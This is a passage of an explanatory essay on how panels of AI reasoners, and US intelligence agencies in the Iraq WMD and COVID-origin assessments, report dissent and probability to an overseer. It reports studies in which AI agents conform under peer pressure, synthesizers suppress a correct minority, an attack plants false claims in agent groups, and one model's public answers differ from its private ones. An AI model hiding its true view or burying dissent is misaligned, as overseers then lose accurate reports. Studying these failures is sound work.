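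*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included a control for answers that change without any influence from other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a thousand. Each agent then answered those questions again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning. When the agents had no information about the others, 37 percent of the answers still changed. Anyone who only compared answers before and after a discussion would have mistaken these changes for conformity.

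Once agents saw what the others had chosen, they replaced 29 percent of the answers that had held steady in that control with a peer's answer. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Preventing them all would have done slightly more harm than good. For the fifth of cases where a switch was most likely, Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged independence. It reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

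These switches would be easier to defend if good arguments had produced the corrections. In another 487 cases, agents kept their answers when they saw only their peers' answers but switched when they saw the reasoning too. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 went from right to wrong, and 175 went from one wrong answer to another. In a separate experiment on cases chosen because agents had seemed easy to mislead, a plausible but false explanation persuaded more agents than a bare wrong answer in all three models tested. With GPT-4o, the share persuaded rose from 64 to 87 percent. The number of peers who were right also mattered a great deal. When the experimenters controlled the four peers' answers, agents ended up right 14 percent of the time if one peer was right, 61 percent if two were, and 89 percent if three were. D, alone against three, would have a hard time even if its analysis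 of the recovery code were flawless.

The exchange did not make the group's verdict more accurate than rethinking alone. A majority vote over the agents' first answers was right 76.2 percent of the time. That rose to 77.35 percent after the agents had rethought alone, and it was the same after they had read each other's reasoning, which required processing 57 percent more text. However, exam questions are an unfavourable test of discussion because every agent has the same information. In the hiring task, the notes are spread among the agents, and a vote without discussion gets the answer wrong when only one or two of the five are informed.

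The overseer therefore needs to know why a reasoner changed its estimate and whether someone can check that reason. An engineer can inspect the log of an interruption test, for example. But if D moved from 70 to 20 percent only because the other three found no problem, there is no such evidence to inspect, and the original 70 percent still deserves her attention.

### From a vote to a written report

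Suppose that D still disagrees with the other three. A vote records its estimate as one vote against three and discards the reason. If the program then reports only the winner, the reader doesn't see the split either. That is easy to prevent, because the program already has the count and only needs to print it. A synthesizer has more freedom because it writes prose, which can present the minority view in many ways or leave it out.

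The medical audit by Zhu and colleagues, which found a correct minority suppressed in 5.1 percent of cases, covered six systems in which several agents, all running on one model, discuss a case:

- In ColaCare and MedAgents, a synthesizer drafts a joint report and the "doctors" review it, round after round, until they agree or reach a limit.
- In MAC (Multi-Agent Conversation), a supervisor decides whether the experts have reached a consensus.
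- MDAgents sends harder cases to larger teams.
- HealthcareAgent has safety reviewers comment on a first analysis before a final agent writes the answer.
- In ReConcile, agents revise their answers after reading each other's, and a vote weighted by stated confidence settles the matter.

Each system answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, with four different models per dataset. Three datasets contain text (licensing-exam questions, research abstracts and expert-level problems), and three contain medical images with questions about them.

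A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the record at fixed steps without interfering. It counted a case as suppression of a correct minority only if a minority stated the correct answer and the synthesis or decision step then kept the majority's wrong one. In one radiology case, a minority noticed enlarged ventricles, but two agents read them as normal, and that reading went into the report.

The rate was under 4 percent at the first synthesis and between 17 and 19 percent in the second and third rounds. The later rounds take place only when the first has not produced a consensus, so the increase doesn't prove that repetition makes a synthesizer worse. The higher figures are probably closer to what an overseer should expect on a question that divides the panel.

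ReConcile has no such score because the auditor looked at how a synthesizer or decision-maker treated a minority view, and ReConcile has neither. A formula adds up the votes instead. A correct minority can still lose, but no agent reads its argument and sets it aside. The 5.1 percent therefore doesn't apply to panels that only vote, and the missing figure isn't a point in their favour.

Synthesizers also chose between conclusions for poor reasons. In 28.8 percent of cases, they treated an agent's role as enough reason to accept its conclusion. On one pelvic scan, two specialists stood by one answer, but the synthesizer chose a different answer from the agent called "Radiology". The same model played every role, so that label came only from a prompt. In another case, three specialists chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging a cancer, and the synthesizer attributed the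 difference to terminology.

Medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's verdicts and found 48 false alarms and 6 missed failures, which shows that it tends to flag too much. Only 40 of those verdicts concerned minority suppression, so the review is a weak check on the minority suppression figure.

### Summaries, and summaries of summaries

Summaries also underrepresent minority views when nobody is trying to reach agreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared how well 18 models summarise public opinion. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each writer whether their view differed from most Americans'. A judge model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

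Every model captured the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A second method of identifying minorities, based on unusual content, selected almost entirely different people. The average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002, so the effect is real but small. Part of it may come from the opinions themselves. Many people who felt outnumbered wrote things like "I'm not sure", and it is hard to say what a faithful summary of that would look like. The judge is also imprecise, since its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. D's objection should be easier to keep because it is specific and comes from one of four reasoners rather than one of a thousand.

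None of these studies followed an analysis through a second summary, where more dissent could be lost. A writer who sees only the first summary can't restore a dissent it left out, and may drop others. For example, a careful report might read, "Three reasoners estimate 10 to 18 percent; one estimates 70 percent because the tests never interrupt a save." One writer might shorten this to "Three of four reasoners see little risk; one has concerns about recovery," and the next to "The panel sees little risk." Each version is a defensible shortening of the one before. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate likewise left out dissents that the classified version contained. If each of three successive summaries kept 90 percent of the dissents, more than a quarter would be lost by the end.

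### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Recording every reasoner's answer before any discussion has the best support. Sheshanarayana and colleagues used it to recover most of the correct answers that reasoners had abandoned. In the groups that Huang and colleagues attacked, almost none of the first answers contained the false claim, but a private poll at the end found it in most agents. The record therefore has to be early as well as private. Keeping it takes almost no extra work, because the agents have to form a first answer anyway. But first answers should be shown beside the final ones, not replace them, because most teams in the hiring task never find out which candidate is better without discussion.

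It is less clear whether agents should see their own first answers during the discussion. In three of the four models that Ni and Zou tested, seeing them made agents somewhat or much less likely to give in, but in Llama it made them more likely to. All of these agents had started out right, and seeing a first answer would presumably also make some agents stick to a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues propose asking agents for private answers in every round. With five agents and three rounds, this raises model calls from 20 to 35. It would expose an agent like GPT-4o mini, whose public and private answers differ, but detecting an agent that has already changed its private answer requires comparing that answer with its first one. Telling agents that honest dissent is welcome takes even less compute, and Mansuri and colleagues found that it increased the gain from discussion. Even so, the reasoning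 models stayed above their critical value under every instruction.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians look at the distribution of votes and the dissenters' reasons before they rely on a panel, but they didn't test whether this improves decisions. Readers who see a majority may also give in to it. It also matters when the votes are counted. An overseer who sees "three to one before discussion, four to none after" can tell that the dissenter switched sides, which she couldn't learn from either count alone.

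Letting the dissenter write or check its own passage has the least evidence behind it. No experiment here tested it directly, and the closest evidence is discouraging. In ColaCare and MedAgents, the agents already review the synthesized report, yet in MedAgents the auditor found unresolved conflicts at 76 percent of the second-round analysis steps it checked. In one case, agents drew opposite conclusions from the same sign on a skull, and the reviewer wrote that their analyses were consistent. But those reviewers were judging a joint conclusion, in a process that ended once they agreed. D might do better at the narrower task of checking only whether the report states its objection correctly.

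To be safer, the company can have D state its objection in two sentences before the discussion starts and copy those sentences unchanged into every later summary, whatever D thinks by the end. If D changes its answer, the report needs one more sentence: "D moved from 70 to 15 percent after A interrupted a save and every record survived."

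## What did intelligence agencies learn about reporting dissent?

American intelligence agencies have long let a dissenting agency write its own passage in a joint report. Their most formal joint report is the National Intelligence Estimate, which answers a question such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts that serves all the agencies, oversees the draft. The agencies comment on it, and their representatives argue over the wording at a coordination meeting before the heads of the agencies approve the text. An agency that still objects can record a different judgment under its own name. Dissents used to go into footnotes, and officials still speak of "taking a footnote", but longer ones now often appear in the main text, in a box headed "alternative view".

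The reader should therefore get one main answer and any serious objection to it. In October 2002, the agencies followed this procedure for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The United States invaded Iraq five months later despite the dissents, some of which turned out to be right.

### The dispute over the aluminium tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs, but they can also serve as the bodies of artillery rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) traces the argument that followed. (The president had asked the commission to find out how the agencies could have been so mistaken about Iraq.)

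The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. It became more confident when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which has the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged them a poor choice for rockets. Analysts at the Department of Energy, which has the nuclear experts, thought Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuge rotors but more likely wanted them for an 81-millimetre rocket. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with the Energy analysts.

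Energy and INR were right. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no sign of a centrifuge programme that used such tubes. There had been good evidence that the tubes were for rockets, because they had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the CIA suspected that the rockets were a cover story, so even this evidence seemed to fit its theory. The majority's serious argument was that Iraq had asked for much tighter manufacturing tolerances than rockets seemed to need. The Survey Group later heard that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly to impress demanding superiors, which nobody in Washington could easily have known.

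The CIA did tell senior officials that the agencies disagreed. It also pointed out, correctly, that they all thought centrifuges *could* use the tubes. The Commission found that this agreement led many analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. A synthesizer could create the same impression in the running case by writing that all four reasoners agree the new version passed its tests. D would accept that sentence, even though it objects that the tests never interrupt a save.

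### Where the dissents appeared

In the October estimate, the agencies took these positions:

| Agency | Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme? | Are the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Yes | Probably not |
| INR (State Department) | Evidence inadequate | Probably not |

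The agencies split five to one on the programme, but the majority was weaker than the count makes it look. Energy, one of the five, rejected the tubes as evidence, while the other four called them "compelling evidence". Energy relied instead on Iraq's other purchases, its efforts to keep its nuclear staff together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. None of the other agencies gave the uranium reports much weight, and the agencies later withdrew the reporting about Niger because it rested on forged documents.

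The agencies split four to two on the tubes. That count gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, the same weight as the department with the nuclear experts. But the Army's rocket specialists were wrong about rockets, so deferring to specialists would not have been a simple fix.

The dissenters recorded their objections in very different ways in the declassified key judgments (the estimate's summary), which *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Horrigan, 2007) reproduces. Energy had one bracketed sentence, which gave its conclusion about the tubes but no reason. Air Force intelligence had two sentences, which denied that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons and pointed out that the new drone's small size suggested reconnaissance. INR had a long boxed paragraph, and the opening lines of the key judgments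 referred readers to it. INR explained that Iraq was buying very large quantities of tubes, had tested them in ways that didn't suggest centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases. An official could have asked a specialist about each of these reasons, but couldn't have done the same with Energy's unexplained conclusion.

INR's doubts about African uranium were much harder to find. The claim that Iraq was vigorously trying to obtain uranium ore appeared on page 24, but INR did not call such claims "highly dubious" until page 84, in a box whose title mentioned only aluminium tubes.

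In the box, INR objected that the evidence was inadequate to show that Iraq was pursuing a coherent nuclear weapons programme at all. The president also received a one-page summary, in which INR's view was that the evidence "indicates, at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". On its own, that sounds like a narrower disagreement about the size of the programme.

### What the public version left out

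A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares it with the parts of the original that the government later declassified. The public version omitted the words "we judge" and "we assess" from five main findings. For example, "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological warfare] agents" became "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents". It also omitted the box of confidence levels, in which the agencies had reported low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

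The public version also left out the objections from Energy, INR and the Air Force. Where agencies disagreed, it used "most analysts", and it explained only once why "some" thought otherwise. The classified text used "most agencies", which lets a reader ask which agencies disagree and what they know about centrifuges. "Most analysts" suggests that a few individuals disagreed, when whole organisations had rejected the judgment. A synthesizer would obscure D's objection in the same way by writing that "most of the analysis" points to a safe release.

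Some omissions made the public version less alarming, as the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges. For instance, it left out the judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The need to protect sources presumably explains other cuts, but it cannot explain the removal of "we judge", which reveals nothing about any source.

### Dissent that everyone could see

The president and his advisers did not depend on the public version. The CIA kept telling senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, and Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the disagreement in his speech to the United Nations. In a July 2003 briefing, which Horrigan also reproduces, a White House official went through the key judgments with reporters, mentioned that Energy and INR saw the tubes differently, and then called the majority's position "the consensus".

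After international inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded, as Energy and INR had, that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the invasion still began in March 2003.

One likely reason is that the dissents left much of the case against Iraq unchallenged. An official who accepted everything INR wrote about nuclear weapons would still have read that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, a judgment no agency disputed. The administration may also have already made up its mind. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it investigated the agencies' mistakes, not how the White House used their work.

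Better reporting could have kept the dissents in the public version, but it could not have made anyone act on those in the classified one. In the running case, D's objection can change the outcome because the overseer has a threshold, an engineer who can check the code, and the power to delay the release. If the company had already promised customers a release date, she might read the objection carefully and release anyway.

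### Where the agencies agreed and were wrong

The agencies largely agreed about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. They judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, probably had a stockpile of up to 500 tons, and had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. After the war, investigators found no mobile facilities and no substantial stockpile. Nearly all the information about the mobile facilities had come from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

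A system for recording dissent does not help when the agencies rely on the same source and make the same assumption. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so analysts reasonably suspected it was doing so again. But the Commission found that this suspicion hardened until analysts in effect required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

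Short reports made matters worse. The President's Daily Brief, a set of brief articles that the president receives each morning, had headlines that left no room for doubt. A series of articles on one topic also seemed to confirm each other, even when all the information came from the same source. Enke and Zimmermann's subjects made the same mistake when they counted computer A's guess four times. A list of the sources behind each judgment might have warned the president about this, but a list of dissents would not have. Some people inside the agencies had serious doubts about Curveball before Powell's speech, but nobody passed them on to him.

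### What Directive 203 now requires

ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, formally Intelligence Community Directive 203, addresses several of these failures. The first version dates from 2007 and the current structure from 2015. The directive has rules on probability words and confidence levels, and it also requires analysts to describe how good their sources are and to explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. Two other rules concern disagreement.

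Analysts should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", particularly when a judgment is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name indicators, meaning developments that would make an alternative more or less likely. Nobody has to believe the alternative or play devil's advocate for it. The rule could therefore have helped with the judgment on Iraq's chemical weapons. No agency dissented from that judgment, but analysts could still have worked out what they would expect to see if Iraq had destroyed its stocks.

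ODNI's rule that analysts must tell readers about significant differences between agencies is only one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about how judgments change over time. It does not define "significant" or specify where the difference should appear, who should word it, or whether the reader should get the reasons. Energy's bracketed sentence from 2002 would probably have satisfied the rule. But the standards apply to every analytic product, so an unclassified version that dropped all the dissents would be hard to defend today.

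Later technical amendments required annual training and gave more independence to the official who hears complaints about biased analysis, but they did not change the rule on differences. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list of the rules, shows no amendment to Directive 203 from 2025 or 2026. But the list also omits the earlier amendments, so this is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

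Working relations between the agencies have changed more visibly. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who say that intelligence sharing across the government and with Congress has slowed and in some cases stopped for a time. *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (Intelligence Online, 2026) describes the CIA as reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and lost security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent. If these accounts are right, the agencies could follow the directive to the letter and still report less dissent, because they cannot dispute evidence they have not seen and their analysts may be too frightened to object.

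### Counting agencies: the origin of COVID-19

For the origin of COVID-19, the agencies have used a different format. Instead of giving one main judgment with dissents attached, they report how many agencies hold each view. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), they agreed that the virus probably first infected people in a small exposure no later than November 2019. They disagreed about whether that exposure came from an infected animal or from a laboratory incident, and they still do:

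| Date | Animal more likely | Laboratory more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Energy, FBI | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Energy, FBI, CIA | Presumably one agency |

The 2025 count is the most recent to become public. It comes from a memo that ODNI released in June 2026 after a lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, which describes the release in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. ODNI and several agencies withheld much of the memo's text.

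This format makes the split easy to see. It also lets the agencies break the question into parts and show how far they agree on each. In the June 2023 report, every agency judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, and almost all judged that nobody had genetically engineered it, so a reader can tell that "laboratory incident" need not mean an engineered virus. The U.S. Intelligence Community also stated in the report that every agency considered both origins plausible.

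But the count does not give the reader a probability. If each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, the formula for independent advisers gives an animal origin a probability of 84.5 percent from the 2025 count of five to three. Yet the council coordinates the agencies' work and borrows staff from them, so perhaps it should not have a vote. Without it, the count is four to three and the probability drops to 70 percent. Neither figure is reliable, because the agencies draw on many of the same reports and scientific papers and so are not independent. The count also does not show how far apart the agencies are, since estimates of 48 and 52 percent would be counted on opposite sides.

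The 2023 report also omits the agencies' specific reasons. Energy and the FBI both favoured a laboratory incident, "although for different reasons", but a reader cannot tell whether those reasons support or contradict each other. The report attributes the overall split to differences in how agencies weigh intelligence, scientific publications and the gaps in both, which is too general for an official to use in deciding what to investigate next.

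Changes in the count can also mislead, because an agency can change its position without new intelligence. Klepper (2025), in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that the CIA's move from undecided to "laboratory" involved no new intelligence and that the agency had low confidence in its conclusion. In the memo, the council wrote that the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position". Two agencies did change their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but the count doesn't show those changes, and the agencies' names are censored in the memo.

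Officials could still make the question of COVID's origin sound settled after the split was published. In June 2026, the departing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released 67 documents with the headline claim that Anthony Fauci, once the government's leading infectious-disease official, had funded the research that "sparked COVID". DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, reviewed them and found no intelligence assessment that reached this conclusion. The documents show analysts weighing competing technical claims, consulting experts on both sides and warning against relying on one thin report. DiResta expects few people to read them closely enough to notice.

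### Do recorded dissents serve the reader?

Critics of national estimates have long complained that coordination weakens the text, because the easiest way to get every agency to accept a sentence is to water it down until nobody objects. One sentence in the 2002 estimate fits this complaint: "All agencies agree" that 25,000 centrifuges built with tubes of that size could enrich enough uranium for about two weapons a year. This didn't help readers decide whether Iraq was building any such centrifuges. But the estimate's main judgments were bold, and the WMD Commission criticised the agencies for failing to admit how little evidence they had, not for being vague.

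The usual reply is that the right to dissent makes clear writing possible. Because Energy and INR could object separately, the majority did not have to weaken "compelling evidence" to win their agreement. But then nobody has to settle the argument. The agencies had disagreed about the tubes for a year and a half when they wrote the estimate, and they kept disagreeing until the war.

Critics also suspect that footnotes help the agencies more than the reader. An agency can point to its footnote if the estimate proves wrong, and it may have written the footnote to serve its own interests. In the late 1950s, for example, Air Force intelligence expected more Soviet missiles than the other agencies did, at a time when the Air Force wanted more missiles of its own. But if a dissenter gives its reasons, as INR did, readers can check them whatever the motive. Without the recorded dissents, the Commission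 would also have found it much harder to establish who had been right about the tubes.

AI reasoners have no budgets to defend, but the company that runs them has its own interests. It could put D's objection on page 84 of an appendix and later say it had disclosed the risk. A record of dissents is more useful for AI reasoners than for agencies in one respect, because a panel may review hundreds of releases a year while agencies write few estimates on any one subject. If the company compares each reasoner's past dissents with defects found later, it can tell the overseer how often D has been right as the only dissenter.

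## Do people and AI models mean the same thing by "likely"?

In the running case, D reports its worry as 70 percent, so the overseer knows how strong it is. Many analysts would instead use a probability word, such as "likely" or "improbable", which stands for a range of probabilities. A synthesizer may also replace percentages with such words to make a report read more smoothly. The overseer can then misjudge how much the reasoners agree, even if the report mentions every reasoner.

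Suppose two reasoners both call a defect "likely", but one means 55 percent and the other 80. The report shows them agreeing when they don't, and an overseer whose threshold for acting is 65 percent should respond differently to the two estimates. If one reasoner writes "probable" and the other "likely", but both mean 70 percent, a careful reader may look for a disagreement that doesn't exist.

### What "serious possibility" meant

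In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate stated that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the text, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

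The people who approved the phrase had understood it differently, and none of them had noticed. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder how many of the others hid similar disagreements.

With a colleague, Max Foster, he drew up a chart. They started with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that the evidence in their line of work could not support such fine distinctions. Their final version had five bands:

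- "almost certain": 93 percent, give or take 6
- "probable": 75 percent, give or take 12
- "chances about even": 50 percent, give or take 10
- "probably not": 30 percent, give or take 10
- "almost certainly not": 7 percent, give or take 5

They reserved "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out "serious possibility" and similar phrases. On the chart, A's 10 percent would be "almost certainly not" and D's 70 percent would be "probable", but B's 15 percent and C's 18 percent fall in a gap between two bands and have no term.

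Some colleagues ignored the chart and others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets". One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" so they could hint at odds when the evidence was too weak for a definite "probably". Kent considered this fudging, but he admitted that many readers were probably poets too, and that a precise writer might not get through to them. He gave up on printing the chart in the back of every estimate and settled for winning over colleagues one at a time.

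Even people who liked fixed meanings chose different ones. Analysts of aerial photographs used "possible" roughly where Kent's chart had "probable", and "probable" where it had "almost certain". If Kent and one of these analysts had both written "probable", they would have seemed to agree while meaning different likelihoods.

### The scale in Directive 203

American agencies now have an official scale. ODNI gives two sets of terms for the same seven bands:

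| Term | Alternative term | Probability | Running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | A (10%), B (15%), C (18%) |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Overseer's threshold (25%), mean of the four (28%) |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | D (70%) |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | |
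| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | |

ODNI urges analysts to stick to one set of terms, and requires a disclaimer from those who mix sets. This should stop readers from looking for a difference between "likely" and "probable". But one reasoner can still use "likely" to mean 55 percent and another to mean 80 percent, since ODNI's definition allows both.

The scale happens to suit the running case. The summary "Three reasoners consider a serious defect very unlikely; one considers it likely" shows that the majority is safely below the overseer's threshold and D is well above it. But no fixed set of bands can match every overseer's threshold. If two reasoners had answered 24 and 26 percent, both would have written "unlikely", although she should release on the first estimate and hold on the second. Estimates of 19 and 21 percent would get different words, although she should release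 on both.

Other organisations define the bands differently. NATO uses "unlikely" for 10 to 40 percent, which would cover all three low estimates and the threshold. It uses "likely" for 60 to 90 percent, so an 85 percent chance is "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" in an American one.

### Do readers learn the scale?

Without a scale, people's readings vary a great deal. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 94 people read sentences about a speaker's beliefs, such as one who considered it "likely" that her boss had two pets. They stated what probability the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. On average, people ranked the 14 expressions in a sensible order. But the most common answer for an expression typically made up only 28 percent of the responses, and two people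 picked at random would have given the same answer less than a fifth of the time.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has tried to solve this by defining words such as "very likely" numerically in a table in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed people sentences from those reports. Some readers got no guidance, some could consult the table whenever they liked, and some saw the numbers beside each probability word. The readers who saw the numbers beside the words came closest to the official meanings.

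The problem also occurs in other languages. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news story about the study, 27 percent of readers understood the words as the IPCC does, and 40 percent did when they also saw the numbers. People mostly took the words for high probabilities to mean lower probabilities than the IPCC intended, and the words for low probabilities to mean higher ones.

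These experiments left open whether the words added anything once the numbers were there. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada. Participants saw NATO's full scale and, moments later, an analyst's forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast contained a probability word, the word with its range, or the range alone. Participants then estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind. Among those who saw only the word in the forecast, 40 percent gave an estimate inside its range. The figure was 69 percent both for those who saw the word with its range and for those who saw the range alone.

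In the group that got only words, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50 percent. This may be partly because the forecast was that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, which could have made people think of the number 50. But words still did worse after Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50, and also among people who had looked at the scale a second time before answering. Even when people had a numerical range in front of them, almost a third gave a best estimate outside it.

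That experiment used NATO's scale. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), Mandel and Irwin reanalysed an earlier experiment that used the American scale and again concluded that the agencies' methods do not get writers and readers to attach the same meaning to a word.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep words like "likely". Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside each term, partly because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. IPCC authors could narrow the range when their data allowed, as in "likely (65–75%)". Mandel and Irwin would drop the words, although their own results show no harm from keeping them. Their better argument is that the standard range in "likely (55–80%)" defines the word, but a reader could easily take it for the analyst's own uncertainty about this event. Writing "70 percent"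 for D avoids the confusion.

### Do numbers change decisions?

Misreading a word matters only if it changes what somebody does. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers. They considered hypothetical decisions, such as whether to send special forces to rescue three hostages in Syria. Some read the analysts' assessments in words, and others read percentages from the middle of each word's range. If numbers make guesses look scientific, the officials who saw percentages should have been more inclined to act and less inclined to wait for more information.

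Percentages had the opposite effect on 199 officials who judged only the hostage rescue. They lowered average support for the mission from 5.3 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. Members of the public recruited online also supported the mission less when given percentages. The other 208 officials judged three different decisions, and in most comparisons their support hardly depended on the format.

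Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether the extra caution reflected more careful thought or a dislike of acting on numbers. A simpler explanation is that the two groups may have been reacting to different probabilities. In the hostage case, the analysts thought the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, and the percentage version put the chance at 35 percent. But Mosteller and Youtz (1990) combined 20 older studies and found that people on average took "unlikely" to mean 16 percent. Officials who read the word may therefore have pictured less than half the risk that the other group saw, which would have made the raid look safer than the analysts' scale implied.

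Producing numbers did cause a problem in a second experiment, in which participants estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme estimates than those who chose from seven terms, and among officials their average error score was 14 percent worse. The least accurate participants caused most of the gap, and the better half showed no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training would reduce the gap. A company can at least measure the problem in a panel of AI reasoners by comparing hundreds of their percentages with what later happened, but to do the same with "likely" it would first have to decide what the word means.

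### The case for words

The usual objection to numbers is false precision. In his textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal warns that they convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. D never ran the recovery code, and nothing it read could distinguish a 70 percent chance from a 67 percent chance. Words are also easier to produce, and studies that Mandel and Irwin cite found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers.

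One reply is that the detail in a numerical estimate often carries information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts of world events and rounded them into categories like those that common probability words stand for, including the terms recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The difference between B's 15 percent and C's 18 may still be meaningless, since AI reasoners may vary by more than that from one run to the next. If they do, the company can write "about 15 percent" or "10 to 20 percent". A word would give the overseer less information, and she would be no more aware of how rough the estimate is, because she would still translate the word into a number of her own.

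Vague wording also helps people who want a particular decision. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people with an incentive to persuade used verbal descriptions strategically. A manager who wanted the release to go ahead could average the four estimates to get 28 percent and report that a defect is "unlikely". This is correct on the agencies' scale, even though 28 percent is above the overseer's threshold.

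The word might sway her even if nobody meant it to. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. For example, "A defect is unlikely" sounds like advice to release, while "There is a 28 percent chance of a defect" leaves her to compare the chance with her threshold.

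### How AI models read the words

If the reasoners and the synthesizer are language models, the overseer also needs to know what models mean by these words. The broadest test so far is *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026). They asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions describes. They presented the expressions one at a time, asked about each ten times, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

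The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. The models also differed most from each other on this word, and people tend to split between reading it as near zero and near 50 percent.

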